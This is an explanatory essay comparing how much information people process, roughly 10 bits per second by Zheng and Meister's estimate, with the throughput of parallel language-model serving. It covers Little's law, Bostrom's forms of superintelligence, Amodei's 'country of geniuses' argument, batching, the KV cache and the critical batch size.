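# Parallel computation and how much AI systems can process compared with people

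## What throughput and latency mean, and the claim about parallel AI

Parallel computation means doing many calculations at the same time instead of one after another. Today's AI systems run on computers that work this way, so a single AI model can carry on many separate conversations at once. A person who has a contract to draft and a proof to check will do one and then the other. Writers on AI often conclude from this difference that one AI system can do the thinking of a very large number of people. The conclusion may be right, but it conflates several quantities that people call "speed", and it is hard to assess until each has its own name.

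### Tokens, copies and instances

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text in units called *tokens*. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word, so a 1,500-word letter is roughly 2,000 tokens. The model is a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, which the developer sets during training. To produce a token, the computer combines the text so far with the weights in one large calculation. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation to produce the next one, so it can't start on token 500 until it has finished token 499.

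Training is expensive, but a developer can spread the expense over everything the model does afterwards. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), a study of machine translation, treats training as a one-time cost because the same model then answers so many requests that answering them soon costs more than training did.

To answer requests, a company loads a model's weights onto a group of chips. Each loaded set of weights is a *copy* of the model. One copy can serve many users at once, because the weights stay the same while the model answers, so the chips can apply them to many conversations in the same pass (engineers call this batching). Each running conversation, or each agent working on a task, is an *instance*. Instances on the same copy share its weights, but each has its own text and some stored intermediate results. The number of instances can therefore be many times the number of copies.

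People in the field use "instance" and "copy" loosely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes of "millions of instances" of a future model and calls them copies in the next line. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on what might follow human-level AI, uses copying differently, to mean duplicating a running system together with its memory, so that two instances start with the same past. Those two instances could still share one set of weights on one group of chips.

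### Throughput, latency and serial speed

*Throughput* is the total amount of work a system completes per second across all its instances. *Latency* is the time one request, or one token, takes from start to finish. A service can have high throughput even when every user waits a long time, just as a container ship moves more cargo per day than a courier but takes longer to deliver each parcel.

*Serial speed* is the number of tokens per second that a single instance produces. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) supposes that a provider runs Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, at 70 tokens per second on one server. Each user then gets about 52 words a second, or a little over 3,000 a minute. This figure does not show how many users the server has at that moment.

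A formula from the study of queues connects these quantities. It bears the name of John Little, an operations researcher, and it reads

L = λW,

where L is the average number of requests in progress, λ (lambda) is the average number that arrive per second, and W is the average number of seconds that each one spends in the system. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, introduce it with a wine cellar. Caroline's cellar holds about 160 bottles and she buys about eight a month. She has no record of when she drank which bottle, yet she can work out that the average bottle stays for 160 / 8 = 20 months.

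Little's Law works because the same total can be calculated in two ways. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* uses the example of a supermarket. If the store opens and closes empty, the total time customers spend inside that day equals the number of customers times the average length of a visit. It also equals the average number of people inside times the length of the day. Dividing both expressions by the length of the day gives L = λW, exactly, for that day, whether customers arrive evenly or in crowds. Third Bit's *Little's Law* (2026) adds that the number of servers and the order of service don't matter either, provided that the system is stable. If requests keep arriving faster than the machines can finish them, the queue grows without limit and L has no settled value.

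*Telling Stories About Little's Law* (Brooker, 2018) applies the formula to computer services, and the formula also applies directly to language models. Suppose that 300 requests arrive each second, each needs an answer of 1,400 tokens, and each instance writes 70 tokens per second. Ignoring queues and the time for reading the request, each request takes 20 seconds, so 300 × 20 = 6,000 requests are in progress at once. If one copy of the weights could serve 100 instances at a time, a number chosen only for the arithmetic, the company would need 60 copies. The throughput is 6,000 × 70 = 420,000 tokens per second.

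If the same company halves its model's serial speed while requests keep arriving at the same rate, each answer takes 40 seconds and 12,000 instances are in progress at once. The company now runs twice as many instances as before, but it finishes the same amount of work and every user waits twice as long, so a count of instances means little without the speed of each.

### A thousand letters and one proof

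The benefit of having many workers depends on the job. Suppose someone has a thousand letters to translate, and each takes an hour. One translator would need a thousand hours, but a thousand translators would need only one, since nobody has to see anyone else's letter first. Machine translation can also be split into independent parts. *The Price of Reasoning* ran its models on about 18,100 separate sentence pairs and estimated the cost from the total running time, at a standard $0.79 an hour. That estimate doesn't depend on how long any one translation took to arrive.

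A long mathematical proof is different. Suppose it has 200 steps, each takes an hour, and each builds on the one before. One mathematician needs 200 hours. A thousand mathematicians can check one another's work or look for a shorter proof, but they still need about 200 hours to complete this one, because nobody can start a step until the previous one is finished. Most real jobs fall between the letters and the proof, and a formula called Amdahl's law gives the largest possible speedup for a job that is partly of each kind.

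This distinction is often lost in discussions of AI. Genewein and colleagues list "internal processing speed" among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence, and they use the term for both faster sequential computation, which they call depth, and more parallel computation, which they call breadth. Both let a system compute more per second, but breadth greatly reduces the time needed for the letters and barely reduces it for the proof, while depth reduces it for both.

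### Faster, more numerous, better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the word for an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually every field, and described three forms. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", as quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any present system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much smarter.

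Bostrom illustrates pure speed with a simulated brain that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological one. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*. The arithmetic is about right, since a five-hour afternoon would hold 50,000 hours of thought, or between five and six years without sleep.

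*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, illustrates the ways of being better with a baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. These correspond to lower latency, higher throughput and higher quality. The post also gives an example of the difference between latency and throughput. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people searching for it would find it only somewhat sooner than one, depending on luck and on how well they divided the search.

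This makes extra speed more useful than a proportional increase in the number of workers. A translator a thousand times faster than normal could work through the thousand letters one after another in the same hour that a thousand ordinary translators would need. The same speed would also cut the 200-hour proof to 12 minutes, which no number of ordinary mathematicians could do by following the same steps. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can do, at least as well, and without the overhead of communication. It considers a possible exception, which is that members of a group may know different things and try different approaches, but gives this little weight because a single fast system could also vary its approach over time.

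Quality is harder to classify, and critics have challenged Bostrom on it. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, pointed out that very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent, and he saw no reason why a great gain in speed should lead to a gain in quality. That view is now partly out of date, because developers have since found that models do better on hard problems when given more computation for each one, so speed can improve quality to some extent. Wilks also remarked that enough parallelism can always raise raw speed. This is true of his example, looking things up in a large store of text, but not of the proof.

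*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) asks whether the faster of two programs is more intelligent if both give the same outputs for the same inputs. If a program plays perfect chess, for example, another program can be faster but can't choose better moves. A comparison of AI with people doesn't have to settle that question, but it must report speed and quality separately, because a system can improve in one without improving in the other.

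### The argument

The best-known statement of the claim about parallel AI is in Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) reported on in January. He describes "powerful AI" that does not yet exist and that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He writes that the computers used to train such a model could run millions of instances of it by about 2027. The model would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the instances could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The essay is not quite consistent about the speed. In a later sentence, Amodei describes AI systems as operating hundreds of times faster than people, but also describes the country as taking ten cognitive actions for every one of ours.

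One can leave out the geniuses and the dates and ask what the reasoning needs in order to apply to any AI system, including present ones. It has four premises:

1. One model can serve very many requests at once.
2. Each instance works at least as fast as a person on the same task.
3. The outputs of the instances add up to useful work.
4. A person does one demanding task at a time.

If all four hold, an AI system does roughly N × s times as much work as one person in the same time, where N is the number of instances and s is the speed of one instance divided by the speed of one person. A thousand instances, each five times as fast as a person, would do the work of five thousand people. With Amodei's figures, one million instances would do the work of 10 million people at the low end of his speed range and 100 million at the high end.

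The product N × s is a throughput, and it applies in full to a pile of letters. For the proof, where each step depends on the one before, the advantage is close to s alone, however large N may be. N and s are also not independent, because the same chips have to supply both. *Inference economics of language models* examines this trade-off, in which running each instance faster generally raises the cost per token, so the same budget buys fewer tokens in total. Multiplying the largest N on record by the largest s on record may therefore describe a system that nobody could build.

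Whether one model can serve very many requests at once depends on the hardware. To find out, we would need to measure how many instances a server can hold at a given serial speed and with a given amount of text in each, and count the servers that exist.

Tokens per second only partly measure how fast a single instance completes a task. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it gives a one-line answer, and an agent may spend much of its time waiting for a program or a website to respond. Amodei similarly writes that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit the model he imagines. Better evidence would come from timing people and AI systems on the same task, from the assignment to a finished result of the same standard.

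The premise that outputs add up to useful work needs a different kind of evidence, because counting tokens doesn't show whether a translation is correct. If ten thousand instances all find the same correct answer, they have done only as much useful work as one instance, and if they all make the same mistake, they have done none. To test the premise, researchers could increase the number of instances, count solved problems, working software or accepted results, and include the time people spend checking.

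Psychologists can test the premise about people by giving someone two demanding tasks at once and measuring how much performance on each declines. They can also measure how fast people read, type, speak and decide when they have only one thing to do. The premise compares the AI system with one individual. A firm with ten thousand employees also does many demanding tasks at once, so the AI system's throughput advantage over the firm would be up to ten thousand times smaller.

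## How fast one person can process information

Adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words per minute, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). Speaking is slower, and *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites a recommended rate of 160 words per minute for narrating a lesson, which listeners can follow comfortably. Typing is usually slower still. People averaged 51 words per minute in a study of 136 million keystrokes, and only a small fraction reached 120, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The speed of human thought lags far behind your internet connection*.

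Speed readers reach about 700 words per minute, but they understand less of what they read. This rate, like those above, is for handling words that somebody has already chosen. People usually write much more slowly when composing than when copying.

Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, used the *bit* as a common unit for comparing activities such as typing, playing a video game and memorising a deck of cards, because words per minute can't measure the last two.

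### Counting behaviour in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten such answers can pick out one possibility from 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. Zheng and Meister ask how uncertain an observer would be about what a person will do in the next second. If the possible actions are a₁, a₂ and so on, with probabilities p(a₁), p(a₂) and so on, the uncertainty is the *entropy*

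H(A) = −Σ p(aᵢ) log₂ p(aᵢ).

This number depends on how finely the observer measures. Recording the position of every finger to a thousandth of a millimetre gives far more distinct actions, and so more bits, than recording only which key went down. Zheng and Meister deal with this by giving the person a task, which determines which differences count. If the task is to copy a manuscript, pressing a different key counts as a different action, but a keystroke that lasts 91 milliseconds counts the same as one that lasts 92.

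They then subtract the part of the behaviour that has nothing to do with the task. The information rate is

I = H(A) − H(A|C),

where C is the context, including the task and everything the person has done so far. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the context. With a perfect typist it is zero, because anyone who can see the manuscript knows which key comes next. A careless typist leaves some uncertainty about the next key, and the rate falls.

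An expert typist manages 120 words per minute, or two per second. At five characters to a word, that makes ten keystrokes per second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each keystroke would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. English is much more predictable than that, since a reader who has seen "the next let" can guess the following letters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries only about one bit per character, so

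2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Meister told The Transmitter that this amounts to about 1,000 different strings of letters that the typist could produce in the next second. The predictability of English should reduce the score, even though the typist has to press every key, because typists rely on that predictability. Their speed drops sharply when they have to copy random letters.

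An average typist, at 51 words per minute, produces a little over 4 bits per second by the same calculation. The famous figure of 10 bits per second is therefore the rate of a very good typist.

For some activities, the possibilities to count are arrangements of objects. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements. In a blindfolded contest, the player studies the cube and then solves it from memory while blindfolded. One record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 65 / 5.5 = 11.8 bits per second. A deck of 52 cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and a champion who memorised one in 12.74 seconds took in nearly 18 bits per second.

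The psychologist W. E. Hick measured much simpler decisions in 1952. His participants watched a set of two to ten lamps and pressed the key that matched whichever one lit up. Their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so that each doubling of the choices added about the same delay. Later experiments of this kind put the rate at around 5 bits per second. Zheng and Meister collected these results and others:

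| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Placing pieces in Tetris, top players | about 7 |
| Typing English, expert | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before a blindfolded solution | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
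| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising drawings of objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |

Several of these rates come from record holders, and many from bursts of less than a minute. Zheng and Meister point out that people seldom work at their limit, so rates over an ordinary working day would be lower. A more recent paper, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (April 2026), reports that people pointing at targets with a mouse reached between 4.8 and 6.4 bits per second, which agrees with the lower part of the range.

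### What arrives at the senses

The eye takes in far more information than a person acts on. Each cone, a cell used for daylight vision, can signal about 100 distinguishable levels of light and change its signal about 20 times per second. Zheng and Meister calculate that one cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones of one eye about 1.6 billion. They divide a round billion by the 10 bits per second at which a person acts, and get a ratio of 100 million.

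That ratio depends on where one measures. The retina compresses the image before it leaves the eye. About a million nerve fibres run from the eye to the brain, and Zheng and Meister put their capacity at 100 million bits per second at most. Xie and Alanwar report a lower figure of about 10 million bits per second, which researchers estimated by recording from seven types of retinal output cells in guinea pigs and scaling the result to the human eye.

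The comparison is also inconsistent. Zheng and Meister count only the part of the typist's output that an observer could not have predicted, but for the cones they count the most that the cells could transmit if each one received an independent signal. In an ordinary scene, neighbouring cones receive much the same light and the view changes little from moment to moment, so the information that arrives must be well below a billion bits. But even 10 million bits is a million times the typist's output, so the puzzle that interests Zheng and Meister remains.

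### Two tasks at once

The eye processes all of this in parallel, but deliberate thought seems to handle one thing at a time. Psychologists have tested this by giving people pairs of very simple tasks.

*Practice effects on dual-task order coordination and its sequential adjustment* (Strobach, 2024) describes the usual design. A participant receives two tasks in quick succession and has to respond to both, giving priority to the first. For example, the participant hears a high or low tone and then sees a letter, and presses one key to identify the tone and another to identify the letter. The experimenter varies the interval between the tone and the letter. When the interval is long, the participant responds to the letter as fast as if there had been no tone. As the interval shrinks, the response to the letter takes longer.

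Psychologists call this delay the *psychological refractory period*, after the short time in which a nerve cell that has just fired can't fire again. The second response can come half a second or more late, according to *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance*. With a half-second delay, a driver at 30 miles per hour would travel about seven metres further before stopping. *On the importance of Task 1 and error performance measures* notes that people may also make more mistakes.

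The standard explanation divides each task into perceiving the stimulus, choosing the response and carrying it out. According to *Better dual-task processing in simultaneous interpreters*, a person can perceive one stimulus, or carry out one response, while doing something else, but has to finish choosing one response before starting to choose another.

Suppose, for illustration, that perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing takes 200 and responding takes 100, so either task alone takes 400. If the tone and the letter arrive together, the participant perceives both in the first 100 milliseconds and chooses a response to the tone by 300. The choice about the letter can only begin then, so it ends at 500. The participant presses the second key at 600, which is 200 milliseconds later than if the letter had come alone. If the letter arrives 100 milliseconds after the tone, its response is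 delayed by 100 milliseconds. If it arrives 200 milliseconds or more after the tone, there is no delay.

Psychologists including Harold Pashler, whose 1994 review of such experiments Zheng and Meister cite, have used this reasoning to find the stage at which one task has to wait for the other. If the experimenter dims the letter so that seeing it takes 50 milliseconds longer, the response to the letter should come 50 milliseconds later when the tasks are far apart. When the tasks coincide, the response should come no later than before, because the participant would have spent those 50 milliseconds waiting anyway. A harder choice about the letter should delay the response by the full extra time the choice takes, whatever the interval between the tasks.

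By the same arithmetic, people do gain something from overlapping tasks. The two tasks took 600 milliseconds together and would have taken 800 one after the other. In a long series of such tasks, the person could finish one every 200 milliseconds, since the choice is the slow part of each. Typists use this overlap when they read ahead while still typing earlier letters. At ten keystrokes per second, a typist has only 100 milliseconds for each, less than anyone needs to react to a single new letter.

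Psychologists disagree about whether the choices queue. The 2025 review *Military applications of transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) for enhanced multitasking performance* calls the serial account "somewhat debated". *Investigating differential practice effects on cued task-order coordination and coordination adjustment* describes an alternative in which both choices run at once but share a limited capacity. In the example above, each choice would then run at half speed and take 400 milliseconds, and the person would press both keys at 600 milliseconds. The response to the tone would come later than under a strict queue, but the response to the letter would come at the same time as it would under the queue, so the person would get no more done. Which account is right therefore matters little for a comparison with AI systems, as long as the total capacity is fixed.

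Practice shortens the delay in responding to the letter, but this doesn't show that people can learn to make two choices at once, because the delay would also shrink if they still made one choice at a time. If a participant first needs 200 milliseconds to choose a response to the tone and only 50 after practice, the letter waits at most 50 milliseconds instead of 200.

*A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice*, a review of training studies, favours another explanation, that people learn to load the rules for both tasks into working memory before a trial begins. In these studies, practice improves the second task more than the first, which the review interprets as better coordination between them. According to the review, some of the improvement could come from processing the two tasks in parallel, since several recent experiments suggest that this is possible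 even at the stage of choosing a response, but parallel processing probably can't explain all the findings. The review also cites evidence that some of the interference arises later, when people carry out the two movements.

So the limit is probably less strict than the simplest version of the theory implies. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* calls the bottleneck "virtually immutable", which seems too strong for well-practised choices between two keys. Simultaneous interpreters, who listen in one language while they speak in another, also do better than other people at paired laboratory tasks. They may have developed this ability through their work, or people who already had it may be more likely to become interpreters. Either way, an interpreter's listening and speaking both serve one task, translating a single speech.

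These experiments concern decisions that take a fraction of a second. None of them trained people to draft a contract while checking a proof, and the results don't seem to suggest that anyone could learn to. Both jobs consist largely of unfamiliar choices, which are the ones that interfere with each other most reliably. A person can alternate between the two jobs, but time spent on one is unavailable for the other.

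### Why a parallel brain thinks serially

The brain has hardware for processing information in parallel. The first area of the cortex to process an image contains about 10,000 modules, each with roughly 100,000 nerve cells, and these modules analyse different small patches of the scene at the same time. Deliberate thought seems to be much less parallel. At a party, the ears receive every conversation in the room, but a guest can follow only one. Chess grandmasters also consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a great advantage.

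Zheng and Meister reject the idea that nerve cells are so unreliable that the brain needs billions of them to make one decent decision. A single cell in the cortex, firing a few times per second, can transmit about 10 bits per second, the same rate as a whole person.

Single decisions also seem to need few nerve cells. Zheng and Meister mention a simulated circuit of 2,000 nerve cells that reproduces many features of how monkeys make simple visual decisions, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into one square millimetre of cortex. A fruit fly navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 cells, and the human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, has enough cells for 5,000 flies. These counts show that the brain has room for parallel decisions, but not that it could keep thousands of them consistent with one another, which might be the most demanding part.

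Zheng and Meister find an evolutionary explanation the most suggestive. The first animals with nervous systems used them to move towards food and away from danger. An animal can move in only one direction at a time, so it would gain nothing from making a second decision in parallel about where to go next. Human thinking may have evolved to use this same machinery. Memory champions, for instance, remember long lists by imagining a walk along a familiar route and leaving an item at each stop.

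This could explain why evolution never produced parallel thought, but not what prevents it in a living brain. Zheng and Meister say that nobody has identified the limited resource that forces thoughts to happen one at a time. They suggest that much of the brain may be occupied with switching between the small tasks that make up everyday life. These tasks follow each other rapidly (making tea takes about 45 of them), and each needs different information from the senses and different movements. Researchers would have had little chance to notice this switching, because in most laboratory studies an animal repeats the same simple choice.

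In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, an essay on brain implants, Jiang (2026) finds the low rate less surprising because much of the complexity of behaviour lies outside the decisions. Someone solving a Rubik's cube by hand decides a few times per second which face to turn. Trained movements, reflexes, touch and the cube's mechanism do the rest. On this view, people don't need to decide quickly because each decision sets off a lot of activity that requires no further decisions.

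### Disputes over the figure

Jiang's account also leads to the best-known objection, which is that reflexes and trained movements do so much that they should be included in the total. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could involve much higher rates, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). In a published comment, which Xie and Alanwar summarise, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that controlling movement engages most of the nerve cells in the central nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person processes.

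Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in the question, roughly estimates that describing a person's posture as it changes takes about 465 bits per second. It counts 14 major groups of joints, allows each one 10 positions and records them 10 times per second, which gives 14 × log₂ 10 × 10. This estimate is generous because it treats every position as equally likely and independent of the last. When someone walks, the position of one knee limits where it can be a tenth of a second later, and the other knee makes much the same movement half a stride later. Applying Shannon's correction for predictability, as Zheng and Meister do for English, would greatly reduce the estimate, though nobody seems to have worked out by how much.

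Zheng and Meister defend the figure by arguing that small variations in movement don't affect the outcome of the task. This argument works well for typing, where the text is the same however hard the fingers strike the keys, but less well for a gymnast or a surgeon, whose task consists of fine movements. Zheng and Meister's laboratory evidence on movement comes from people who moved an arm between targets, which leaves out balance, posture and most of the body. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are probably right that 10 bits per second is too low for a whole person. Their objection matters little when comparing people with language models at desk work, and Xie and Alanwar likewise use the figure only for language, reading and deliberate choice. Using it to compare a dancer with a robot would be a serious mistake.

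A related objection is that people absorb a great deal without noticing. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and their visual cortex adapted. The kittens saw edges with orientations in a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, and learning this fact perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This shows that the brain can learn very little from a large flow of images, but it is only one example. People also learn, mostly without trying, to recognise thousands of faces and voices, and the experiment doesn't measure how many bits that takes.

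Zheng and Meister's own figures for reading and speech are three or four times the headline figure, so they look like counterexamples. For speech, the difference depends largely on what is counted. The 39 bits per second comes from multiplying the information in each syllable by the number of syllables per second, without accounting for much of the predictability of whole phrases. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025), a paper on comparing animal communication with speech, cites a separate estimate of about 13 bits per second at the level of words. Zheng and Meister also get 13 for a narrator speaking 160 words per minute, at one bit per character.

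The reading figure is probably too high. It assumes that the eye rests on a spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds, takes in seven to nine letters and moves on to new ones. That makes 28 to 45 letters per second, or 336 to 540 words per minute at five letters to a word, which is well above the 238 that Xie and Alanwar report. Zheng and Meister describe 700 words per minute as triple the normal rate, which implies a normal rate of about 233. At 238 words per minute and one bit per letter, a reader takes in about 20 bits per second. Even this assumes that every letter makes a difference to the reader, which isn't always true, since people sometimes finish a page with no idea what was on it.

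With these corrections, the language figures range from roughly 4 bits per second for the average typist to 20 for the average reader. Zheng and Meister consider many of their estimates reliable only to within a factor of two either way, so "about 10" is a fair summary. The figure for recognising objects remains high. Participants saw 16 drawings for half a second, and most could name two. If there are about 1,000 nouns to choose from, each name carries 10 bits, so naming two in half a second gives 40 bits per second. But the participants didn't have to sustain this rate, and the half second doesn't include the time they needed to say the words.

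A more basic doubt is whether bits are the right unit. Sayood (2018) notes in *Information Theory and Cognition* that Shannon warned against applying his theory carelessly outside communication engineering. The theory deals with whole sets of possible messages, while a person thinking is usually concerned with one message and what it means. A typist copying a shopping list has the same measured bit rate as one copying an equally predictable page of a proof at the same speed, whether or not either understands the text.

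People also often feel that they think faster than they can speak or type. Elon Musk cites this as a reason for building brain implants, which would let people communicate without the delay of using their fingers. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second. They make a good argument from perception. The cube solver needs about as long to take in the cube as to turn it, so slow hands can't be the whole explanation. Jiang is more cautious and leaves open whether people have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings, because nearly all the measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies. Implants are still too slow to settle the question. One reported in 2023 turned intended speech into text at up to 62 words per minute, about half the speed of an expert typist.

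But counting only the bits a person produces leaves out much of their thinking. A chess player who considers a position for ten minutes and then chooses among 32 legal moves has produced at most 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. During those minutes, the player may have examined dozens of lines of play and rejected all but one. The measure excludes the rejected lines, so it greatly understates how hard the player was working. The same problem arises with a language model that reasons at length before giving a short answer.

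## How one server handles many requests at once

A language model answers a request by first reading the input and then writing the output, and the hardware is far more efficient at reading than at writing. If someone asks for a 1,000-token summary of an 8,000-token report (about 6,000 words), the server reads the report in the first stage and writes the summary in the second.

### Reading the input and writing the answer

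Engineers call the reading stage *prefill*. The server has all 8,000 tokens from the start, so its chips can process them in parallel. At each of the model's layers, they compute two lists of numbers for every token, a *key* and a *value*. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the keys to find which earlier tokens matter, and takes in information from them through their values. The server stores the keys and values in memory, in what is called the *KV cache*, so it doesn't have to recompute them for every word of the summary.

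The writing stage is called *decode*. Writing the summary takes about 1,000 passes through the model, one after another, and each pass adds the new token's keys and values to the cache.

In every pass, the chip has to move the weights from its main memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, because the fast storage near those circuits is too small to hold them between passes. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has about 50 megabytes of this storage, while even a small model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Moving the weights hardly matters during prefill, because the chip moves each weight once and uses it for thousands of tokens. During decode for a single user, it moves all 16 gigabytes to produce each token.

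Batching lets many users' requests share one transfer of the model's weights. If the server has 100 conversations in progress, it can move the weights once and use them to compute the next token in each.

Arya and Simmhan (2025), in *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators*, measured the effect of handling many requests at once on a small Nvidia computer that costs about $2,200. They ran Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights. With one request at a time, the computer processed 25 tokens per second and finished in 3.7 seconds. With 128 requests at once, it processed 956 tokens per second and finished them all in 12.9 seconds. It did 38 times as much work per second, but each user waited about three and a half times as long.

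### The critical batch size

Ege Erdil of the research institute Epoch AI gives a simple formula for this in *Inference economics of language models*. The time for one pass, in which every instance in the batch gets one token, is

t = max(p·N / B, 2·N·b / C).

The symbols are:

- N, the number of weights in the model
- p, the number of bytes that each weight takes up
- B, the memory bandwidth, or how many bytes per second the chip can move out of its memory
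- b, the batch size, or how many instances share the pass
- C, the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second.

The weights take up p·N bytes, so moving them takes p·N / B seconds, however many users there are. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the arithmetic takes 2·N·b / C seconds and grows with the batch. The formula uses the larger of the two times instead of their sum because a chip can move the weights for one part of the model while it does the arithmetic for another part. It leaves out the KV cache and any communication between chips, so it suits a model that runs on a single chip and processes short texts.

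For small batches, moving the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, and another user adds nothing to the time. This stops when the two are equal:

p·N / B = 2·N·b / C, which gives b* = p·C / (2·B).

N cancels out, so this *critical batch size* b* is the same for large and small models. An H100 moves about 3.35 trillion bytes per second and can do 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, or two bytes per weight. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) lists the same operation rate for the H800, a version of the chip for the Chinese market. The critical batch size is then 2 × 989 / (2 × 3.35) ≈ 295, or about 300 requests.

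For a model with eight billion weights on one H100, the formula gives:

| Batch size | Time per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | 209 | 209 |
| 100 | 4.8 ms | 209 | 20,900 |
| 295 | 4.8 ms | 209 | about 62,000 |
| 590 | 9.5 ms | 105 | about 62,000 |

A single user gets 209 tokens per second and leaves more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Serving another 294 users adds almost nothing to the operator's costs. With fewer than 295 users in total, each token costs more but doesn't arrive any sooner. Beyond 295, additional users only slow everyone down, and Erdil concludes that an operator should send them to another copy of the model.

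The figure of 300 depends on the chip. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two doesn't change it for the H100, because the chip does one-byte arithmetic about twice as fast. But the figure is far lower for the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. LMSYS lists the H20 at 148 trillion operations per second, and its memory moves about 4 trillion bytes per second, so b* is 37.

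The example of Llama 3 70B running at 70 tokens per second on one server does not state how many users the server has, but the same arithmetic gives an estimate. Erdil also assumes that the server, which has eight H100s, uses 15% of its arithmetic capacity, or about 1.2 quadrillion operations per second. Each token takes 140 billion operations, so the server can process about 8,500 tokens per second. If all of these are output tokens, it can serve about 120 users at once at 70 tokens per second each.

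### Long texts

With longer texts, the KV cache can fill the memory before a server reaches the critical batch size. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, stores a key and a value in each of its 32 layers. Each key and each value contains 1,024 two-byte numbers, so the cache takes up 131,072 bytes per token, compared with four or five bytes for the token's text.

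An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. This model's weights take up 16, leaving 64 for the caches. If each user has 1,000 tokens of text, nearly 490 users fit, more than the critical 300. With 8,000 tokens each, only 61 fit, and with 128,000, only three.

The caches also take time to read. In each pass the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch, but it has to read every instance's cache separately because each user's text is different. With 61 users and a full memory, the chip reads 80 gigabytes per pass instead of 16. The pass takes 24 milliseconds instead of 4.8, so each user gets about 42 tokens per second. The total is about 2,600 tokens per second, or 4% of what the formula gives for short texts.

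Arya and Simmhan saw the same trend on their small computer. When the computer handled 32 requests to Llama 3.1 8B at once, raising the combined length of input and output from 128 to 1,024 tokens cut throughput from 271 tokens per second to 107.

Developers have responded by compressing the cache. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights, but its cache takes only about 35,000 bytes per token, roughly a quarter of what Llama 3.1 8B needs. In exchange, it does three or four times as much arithmetic when it looks back at earlier text during decode, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). This is usually worthwhile because decode leaves much of the arithmetic capacity idle.

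More memory per chip also helps. SemiAnalysis, a research firm which runs the public AI hardware benchmark InferenceX, compared two generations of Nvidia racks on a large DeepSeek model. The newer chips had 50% more memory, which allowed an arrangement that didn't fit on the older ones. At moderate speeds per user, the newer chips did 2.31 times as much work per dollar, even though they cost about 20% more to run.

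### Keeping the batch full

Early serving systems collected a batch of requests and ran it until the last one had finished. This wastes capacity when answers differ in length. Suppose 99 requests need 100 tokens each and one needs 1,000. For the last 900 passes, 99 of the batch's 100 places are empty. The server produces 10,900 tokens out of a possible 100,000.

Orca, a serving system from 2022, introduced what engineers now call *continuous batching*. After every pass, it replaces any finished request in the batch with a waiting one. The long answer still takes as many passes as before, but the other 99 places can take new requests while it runs.

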